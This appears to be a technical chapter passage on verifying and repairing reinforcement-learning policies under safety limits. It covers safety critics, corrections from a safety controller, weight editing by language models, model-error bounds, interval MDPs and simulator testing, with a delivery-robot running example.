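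Once a developer has a failing run, working out how to change the weights can still be hard. The outcome depends on every action along the run, so a training program would have to trace the effect of each weight through many uses of the same network, and the calculated effects can grow out of control. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a second network, the safety critic, to predict how safe a run will be from its first state. If c(s) is a safety score that is negative in unsafe states, the critic estimates

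V(s₀) = min c(sₜ), over all steps t of the run.

This V is a safety score, unlike the crash probability V(s) of earlier sections. A counterexample is a starting state from which the run becomes unsafe. The environment is deterministic, so one run from a starting state is enough to tell whether it is a counterexample.

The repair alternates between training the critic and training the policy. First, it trains the critic to give every current counterexample a negative score. Then it trains the policy to raise the critic's scores for those starting states to zero or more. The critic's scores may be inaccurate for the new policy, so the process repeats until no known counterexamples remain.

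Boetius and Leue point out that this process can cycle. After the policy changes, the critic trains on the new policy's failures and may stop giving low scores to the old ones. The policy can then avoid low scores by returning to its original, unsafe weights. They suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data, much as the robot's developer had to keep both counterexamples. They haven't tested the method experimentally. In a random environment with a known MDP, a developer could train the critic on exact crash probabilities, which a model checker already computes for every state of the induced chain.

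### Learning from a safety controller's corrections

The method of Zhou and colleagues starts with a network that a safety controller already supervises. The controller uses a model of the system to predict a few steps ahead and takes over if the network's action would make a violation unavoidable. Each takeover provides an example of a safe action in a state where the network's own action was unsafe. These examples come from individual corrected runs, not probabilistic counterexamples.

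The simple version of the repair runs the network and controller together, adds all the resulting states and actions to the training data, and trains the network to copy them. It repeats this until the controller doesn't intervene in a whole batch of runs. In the 2020 experiment, a batch had 20 runs. If 13% of runs needed an intervention, a batch that size would still have about a 6% chance of containing none, so a batch without interventions is weak evidence that the network meets a limit of 0.05.

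Copying the controller can also make the network worse at its task, because the controller considers only safety. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra cost that the interventions cause over a run of H steps, when each step costs between 0 and 1:

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2.

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. The last term grows with the square of the run's length. The bound is loose. For H = 100, it exceeds the highest possible cost once about 2% of runs have three or more interventions.

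A second version of the repair is meant to keep the network close to the original. It adjusts the safe runs from the simple version to match the original network's behavior as closely as possible without breaking the safety rule. It then trains the network on the adjusted runs and repeats the process.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions of the repair on a car that had to reach a mountain top without going too fast at the end. The original network took 83.8 steps on average but always broke the speed limit. The simple repair took 89.3 steps and the second version took 84.9, so the second version removed about four fifths of the delay that the simple repair had added. The safety controller never had to intervene in the final runs.

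### Language models that edit the weights

In the weight-space paper of November 2026, described earlier, Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write and edit networks' weights. Each model receives the PRISM code, the requirement and the size of the network. After writing a first version, it can correct the network using a list that Storm computes from the MDP of states where the network's action is not optimal. It can also edit the weights after COOL-MC finds that the policy breaks the requirement. The process keeps the best network that Storm has checked.

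Writing weights by hand, so to speak, makes it possible to change one decision without disturbing others. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. For the robot, let the surface input be 1 on ice and the low-battery input be 1 in s3. A neuron that computes

max(0, surface − low battery)

outputs 1 at the icy fork and 0 on the dry fork and in s3. Connecting it to the output for "slow" with a large weight would change only the robot's decision on ice. The shared constant in the earlier example could not do this.

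In 23 of Gross's 24 runs, the policy met the requirement at its first model check. The exception was a taxi network that had to meet the fuel-reserve requirement from the first section. The language model's first network met it with probability 1, even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Correcting the network with the list of optimal actions raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model check, the language model edited the weights and the probability returned to 1.

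The share of optimal actions is a poor guide because it counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, where even thousands of bad decisions do no harm. One bad decision on the taxi's route, such as driving past the fuel station, can ruin every run. The avoidable shares from the earlier section give unreached states no weight.

The feedback gave the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated run of up to 60 steps, but it did not include a counterexample or mark the states responsible for the violation. The language model had to find the cause from the PRISM code. The simulated run probably helped a lot here, because a policy that meets the requirement with probability 0 fails every time. For the delivery robot, which crashes with probability 0.13, a simulated run would usually show a successful delivery. A critical subsystem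 would be more useful there, but Gross did not test this kind of feedback.

The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the taxi's network had about 1,600 weights. Even so, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had a row or two too many or too few.

None of the networks had been trained by reinforcement learning, either. The language models were editing networks they had designed themselves, with notes on what the neurons were supposed to do. Gross suggests that the same feedback could repair a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but such a network would have no notes, and its weights would be much harder to interpret.

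## What the results are worth when the environment model is approximate

The repaired robot, which speeds only on the dry fork and charges in s3, has a checked crash probability of 0.038. That figure assumes that charging leads to a crash with probability 0.02. If the real probability is 0.10, the robot crashes with probability

0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

and breaks its limit of 0.05. The lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve also rises, from 0.032 to 0.064, so no further repair to the policy would help. The owner needs a safer charger.

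The trained policy never charges, so its 0.13 doesn't change and the robot's driving records contain no data on charging. Repairs tend to send a system into states that the old policy avoided, which is where a model built from records is likely to be least accurate.

### Four kinds of model error

A model can be wrong because someone estimated its probabilities from limited data, cut a continuous quantity into coarse cells, left out a variable, or collected the data under different conditions. Each kind of error can hide a fault or invent one:

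| Kind of error | Example | Checked | Real | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability | charging crashes with probability 0.10, not 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.07 | hides a fault |
| Estimated probability | speeding on ice crashes with probability 0.04, not 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.046 | invents a fault |
| Coarse cells | the network speeds on black ice but not on light ice | 0.038 | 0.124 | hides a fault |
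| Coarse cells | the network speeds on light ice but not on black ice | 0.13 | 0.044 | invents a fault |
| Missing variable | charging is riskier in cold weather, when the robot needs it | 0.038 | 0.07 | hides a fault |
| Missing variable | the records of speeding on ice come from robots with worn tyres | 0.13 | 0.046 | invents a fault |
| Shift | summer records without ice, robot used in winter | 0.05 | 0.13 | hides a fault |
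| Shift | winter records, robot used in summer | 0.13 | 0.05 | invents a fault |

In the rows on coarse cells, the model uses a single icy state to cover all degrees of iciness. Half of the ice is light and half is black. Speeding leads to a crash with probability 0.05 on light ice and 0.45 on black ice, for an average of 0.25. The tool queries the network once, on light ice, and applies the output to the whole cell.

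Even when the checked probability is right, coarse cells can obscure which states account for the avoidable risk. If the network speeds on all ice, the checked probability of 0.13 is correct, and the icy fork has an avoidable share of 0.092. But black ice accounts for 0.086 of that share, so a developer who slows the robot on all ice gives up speed on light ice for a gain of only 0.006.

The missing-variable rows have the same numbers as the rows for estimated probabilities, but collecting more records of the same kind would not correct them. A model can also lack memory of earlier conditions. Suppose a longer route has four forks, and the battery runs flat only if all four are icy. A model that draws each surface independently gives this a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. If the weather stays the same all day, so the forks are either all icy or all clear, the real probability is 0.4.

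A shift changes how often the robot reaches each state, and therefore how the faults rank. With ice on only 1% of trips, the avoidable share of speeding on ice is 0.0023 and that of speeding on the dry fork is 0.0099, so a developer would start with the dry fork. The gaps are still 0.23 on ice and 0.01 on the dry fork because they don't depend on how common ice is, which makes them the safer guide when conditions may change. But gaps can be wrong for other reasons. For example, if charging really crashed the robot more than a quarter of the time, going slow on ice would be the mistake.

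The sepsis model is open to all four kinds of error. Its 716 clinical states are clusters of patients, and the network receives the average measurements of each cluster, so nobody has checked what the network would do for a patient who differs from the average. With 25 possible treatments per state, the model has about 17,900 combinations of state and treatment to estimate from about 17,000 patients. Each patient contributes several steps, but the data on unusual treatments must be sparse. A cluster also contains little information about a patient's earlier condition and treatment. The records date from 2001 to 2012, so, as Gross points out, changes in clinical practice may limit their relevance. Gross also repeats the benchmark creators' warning against using it to guide medical practice.

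In the bridge study, the main missing variable is the bridge's real condition. Gross assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct, but cites evidence that trained inspectors can rate the same component several points apart and that routine inspections often miss internal corrosion. A model that allowed for inspection errors would need data about them, and such data rarely exist.

### How much data a certificate needs

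Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for an estimated probability, whatever the true value is. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states it for K independent samples between a and b, with sample average X̄ and true mean μ:

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε² / (b − a)²)

A crash either happens (1) or doesn't (0), so b − a = 1. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of

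ε = √(ln 40 / 2K).

Suppose the robot has charged 200 times and crashed four times. The estimate is 0.02 and the margin is 0.096, so the true probability could be as high as 0.116. The repaired policy's crash probability could then be 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.116 = 0.076, so the developer can't certify that it meets the limit of 0.05. To certify it, the developer needs an upper bound of at most 0.05 on the charging risk, which means a margin of at most 0.03. That takes about 2,050 samples, if the estimate stays at 0.02 and the developer knows all the other probabilities exactly.

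Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a probability near one half, so it needs more data than necessary when crashes are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. For four crashes in 200, its upper end is 0.0504, which gives the repaired policy a crash probability of up to 0.0502, just over the limit. Five crashes in 250 would lower that bound to 0.048, which meets the limit. The developer has to choose the method before seeing the data, because trying several intervals and keeping the one that passes invalidates the guarantee.

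In practice, the other probabilities are estimates too. The repaired policy's result depends on the frequency of ice, the risk of speeding on the dry fork and the risk of charging. If all three estimates have the same margin ε, the worst case is

0.038 + 0.03ε + 0.6ε + 0.4ε = 0.038 + 1.03ε.

To be 95% sure of all three estimates at once, the developer can allow each a 1.67% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 17,600 samples for each. The developer can also use the coefficients to decide where to collect data first. An error in the frequency of ice hardly matters, because the repaired robot is about equally safe at both forks.

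Proving the original fault takes much less data than certifying a policy, because a counterexample needs good estimates only for its own transitions, not for every transition the policy can reach. The critical subsystem {s0, s2, crash} has only two transitions, and a developer can check it using the lowest plausible probability for each. After 1,000 trips with the trained policy, about 400 of them icy, those probabilities are about 0.353 for reaching ice and 0.176 for crashing there. Their product is 0.062, which is still above the limit.

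### Small errors over many steps

The robot's trips last at most three steps. Over longer runs, small errors can accumulate, and there is a simple bound on how much.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For charging, it is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within distance e of the real one. Suppose also that one robot in the model and another in the real world start in the same state and follow the same policy.

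*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* cites the standard result that one can pair the outcomes of two distributions so that they differ with a probability equal to their distance. As long as the two robots are in the same state, they therefore move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. They stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. One can crash without the other only if they have separated, so

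|P_real − P_model| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 0.001 and H = 200, the bound is 0.18. The stockout probability of 0.029 in the platelet study covers 200 steps, so if every step in that model could be off by 0.001, the real probability could be as high as 0.21. To guarantee the 200-step result to within 0.01, e would have to be about 0.00005. By Hoeffding's inequality, even an action with only two outcomes would then need about 730 million samples.

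Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same rate of decay by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap after each step. Adding up the errors instead gives a bound of Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error per step. The two bounds are almost the same for short runs. But at 2,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the overlap bound is 0.86, while the summed bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

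Lobel and Parr also give an example that attains their bound. In one model, a system stays in a good state forever, and in the other it leaves with probability e at each step and never returns. After H steps, the probability of being in the good state differs between the models by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H. A developer who knows only e and H therefore cannot get a tighter bound.

Most models have errors that do less harm than the bound allows. For the repaired robot, e = 0.08 and H = 3 give a bound of 0.22, but the real change is 0.032 because the only error is in a state that the robot reaches on 40% of its trips. A developer who knows which transitions are doubtful should vary those directly.

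The error bound also applies to repairs. The policy that is safest in the model can be less safe in the real environment than the truly safest policy, by up to twice the bound. This follows from an argument that Lobel and Parr give for rewards.

### Checking the worst case

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one value. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) builds one from recorded runs. It computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each uncertain transition and divides the permitted chance of error among the intervals.

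To find the worst case, a program works backwards through the states. In each one, it gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states. If the worst case is within the limit, the policy is safe in every environment that the intervals allow. With a charging risk from 0 to 0.116, the repaired robot's crash probability lies between 0.03 and 0.076, so the check is inconclusive.

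A developer can still use the worst case to choose between actions. Charging after going slow has a worst-case risk of 0.116, which is lower than the 0.25 risk of speeding on ice. The developer can therefore be confident that the repair is an improvement before having enough data to certify it.

A developer can also widen the intervals by judgement to cover a possible shift. Suppose ice could occur on 20% to 70% of trips. If the other probabilities stay as in the original model, the repaired policy's crash probability is between 0.029 and 0.044, which is within the limit. The trained policy's crash probability is between 0.09 and 0.19.

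These checks are conservative, because they may combine the worst value of every interval even if no single environment has all of them. They also get harder to pass as the model grows, because more transitions share the same permitted error, which makes each interval wider. Lally and colleagues saw this in their sepsis and aircraft models, where the guaranteed results fell slightly further below those for exact probabilities than in smaller models.

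An interval can't account for a transition that isn't in the model. Lally and colleagues assume that the developer knows which next states are possible. If charging can also leave the robot stranded on the road, and the model omits this, a worst-case check will omit it too. They leave to future work hidden variables, such as the worn tyres in the table, that affect both the recorded actions and their outcomes.

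### Learning the states from data

With interval models, someone still has to decide where one state ends and the next begins. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn these boundaries from runs of a trained policy in a continuous environment. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to map each real state to one of a finite number of codes. The codes become the states of a small MDP that Storm or PRISM can check. Training also produces a distilled policy, which chooses its actions based on the codes.

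The method measures how well the small MDP matches the environment. Let φ(s) be the code of state s. For a real state and action, compare the distribution of the code that really comes next, written φP, with the distribution P̄ in the small MDP. The transition loss is the average distance between them:

L = E[ d_TV( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ]

The average is over the states and actions that the distilled policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this loss and a similar one for rewards limit how far values in the two models can differ, and they show how to estimate both losses from samples with a stated confidence. They also require all states in a code to have the same labels, so that no code mixes safe and unsafe states. Ji and Filieri's abstraction allows some safe points in its unsafe boxes and has no comparable measure of its transition errors.

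An average can hide a large error in a rare state. If the policy spends one step in a thousand in some state, the model could be completely wrong there and add only 0.001 to the loss. The trained robot never enters s3, so an abstraction learned from its runs would have no information about charging, and the developer would have to learn a new abstraction after the repair.

The guarantee also applies to the distilled policy, not to the original network. The two may act differently in the states that matter, so a developer who wants to rely on the guarantee should deploy the distilled version. The bounds are on discounted probabilities, which weight a crash at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 200 steps counts 0.13 times as much as an immediate one. Discounting may suit a robot on short trips, but it is a poor fit for a limit on failures over many years.

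### Whether a particular crash was avoidable

After an accident, an investigator may want to know whether the same crash would have happened if the robot had acted differently, but even a perfectly accurate MDP may not be enough to answer this.

Suppose the robot speeds on the dry fork and crashes. The crash probability there is 0.05 at high speed and 0.04 at low speed. The same MDP fits two explanations. If both kinds of crash come from the same obstacles, and a slow robot avoids a fifth of them, this crash would still have happened at low speed with probability 0.8. If instead fast robots crash by skidding and slow ones crash because other vehicles run into them from behind, going slow would have prevented this crash.

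In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) compute the range of answers over all causal models that fit the MDP. They add two assumptions to keep the ranges useful. One is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative action. For the crash on the dry fork, their formulas give a range from 0.04 to 0.8, which leaves the answer very uncertain even with the record of the crash.

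The crash on ice is much clearer, because every compatible causal model gives the same result. If the robot had gone slow, it would have reached s3, where charging is a separate chance event with a crash probability of 0.02.

The width of the ranges obtained from a record also depends on how random the environment is. The average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a more random version. Earlier work usually avoided such ranges by choosing one causal model, most often Gumbel-max. When Lally and colleagues tested both approaches on the worst compatible causal model, the policies that allowed for every compatible model did better in all five environments. On Frozen Lake, for example, their average worst-case reward was 37.3, compared with 2.6 for the Gumbel-max policies.

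That method requires exact transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues remove this requirement by using interval MDPs estimated from recorded runs. In one test, they used recordings of a worse policy to estimate the value of an optimal one, which was 333. The estimated range was 183 to 398 on average with a model learned from 10,000 runs, and 241 to 389 with one learned from a million. The range is 249 to 387 even with the exact MDP, so nearly all of the remaining width comes from the unknown causal model, and more data would not remove it.

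Their program also finds the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen result in every compatible model. For one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most paths, and changing two let more than 60% of the paths reach the goal. The resulting plan depends on the time step as well as the state, so a developer can't copy it directly into a memoryless network.

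Someone repairing a policy usually doesn't need this analysis, because the avoidable shares compare averages over all runs, and those averages depend only on the transition probabilities. The causal model matters to someone who has to assign responsibility for a single accident.

### Testing in the simulator

If a detailed simulator exists, a developer can skip the formal model and run the network in the simulator many times. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Python tool for this. The tool works with any environment that uses Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, and estimates each requested probability or average with a confidence interval.

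The developer would need about 12,800 simulated trips to certify the repaired robot by Hoeffding's inequality, if the crash rate came out at 0.038. Trips of 2,000 steps would require the same number, because each trip counts as one sample and errors don't build up from step to step. The simulator may also include continuous states and memory that a small MDP has to leave out.

PyDSMC's default confidence intervals assume that the sample is large enough for the average to follow a bell curve, and their real coverage can fall below the stated 95%. Sound methods, such as Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson's, guarantee at least 95% coverage. After 1,000 runs without a collision, for example, the default interval has zero width, as if collisions were impossible, while Clopper–Pearson's still allows a collision probability of up to 0.0037. A developer checking a safety limit should therefore switch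 on the sound methods.

Several estimates together can point to a fault. In one benchmark, an agent had to cross a grid with moving obstacles. It reached the goal in only 49% of runs, but its reported collision probability was 0.0 and its runs averaged 112 steps out of a possible 144. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out.

But PyDSMC doesn't produce a critical subsystem, so, as with COOL-MC's queries, the developer has to know what to ask. Simulation is also a poor way to study very rare events. In the platelet model, the lowest achievable stockout probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would take more than three billion runs to expect one stockout. A simulator is also a model of the real world, and the intervals don't account for the differences between the simulator and the real world.

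### Small models as debugging aids

Gross argues in the 2026 bridge study that a developer doesn't need an accurate model to debug a policy. He writes that a small PRISM model with the same essential structure is sufficient, even if the policy was trained in a large or continuous environment. The computed probabilities apply only to that model. But faults such as the bias towards bridge 1, or the lower spending near the end of the planning period, belong to the policy and could "potentially carry over to similar environments".

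Gross trained and checked the policy on the same MDP, so the study doesn't test whether the results hold when the environment model is approximate. The closest Gross came was changing the maximum budget from 10 to 9 or 11. The probability of running out of money stayed below about two in a million, but that is little evidence of whether the same faults would appear with different deterioration rates.

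The argument is sound for some findings and not for others:

| Finding in the small model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The network picks a certain action for a certain input | Yes, if the real system produces that input |
| The policy spends less when the year input is late | Probably, if the other inputs are realistic |
| One input matters most on average | Only if the policy meets similar states about as often |
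| One action is safer than another | Only if the gap is larger than the model's errors |
| The policy fails with probability 0.0355 | No |
| The model contains no violation | No |

The bias towards bridge 1 belongs in the third row because Gross averaged the slopes over the states that the policy reaches in this model, and the policy would reach different states with other deterioration rates. The late savings are better evidence about the policy itself, because they appeared when Gross changed only the network's input. The number of bridges that fail as a result still depends on the model.

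The robot example shows how much easier it is to transfer a diagnosis than a certificate. With the other probabilities fixed, the diagnosis that the robot should slow down on ice and charge holds as long as charging causes a crash less than 25% of the time, while the certificate that the repaired robot meets its limit holds only up to 5%. A rough model can support a diagnosis, which a developer can then test elsewhere. But it can't certify a policy, because the policy may fail due to something the model leaves out.

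A proper test of Gross's claim would start with policies trained in a detailed simulator, some with known faults planted in them. Someone who hasn't seen the failures would write the small model and use it to predict which decisions are at fault and what each repair would achieve. The researchers would then apply the repairs in the simulator and, for comparison, make an equal number of changes at randomly chosen states. They would also count the simulator failures that the small model missed. Repeating the test with progressively cruder models would show how much structure is essential, which Gross's wording doesn't specify.

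By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,000 simulated trips with each policy are enough for such a test to tell a crash probability of 0.13 from one of 0.038. If the real risk from charging were 0.10, the repaired robot would crash on about 7% of its trips. The developer would learn that the small model had identified the right decisions to change, but that the robot still doesn't meet its limit.
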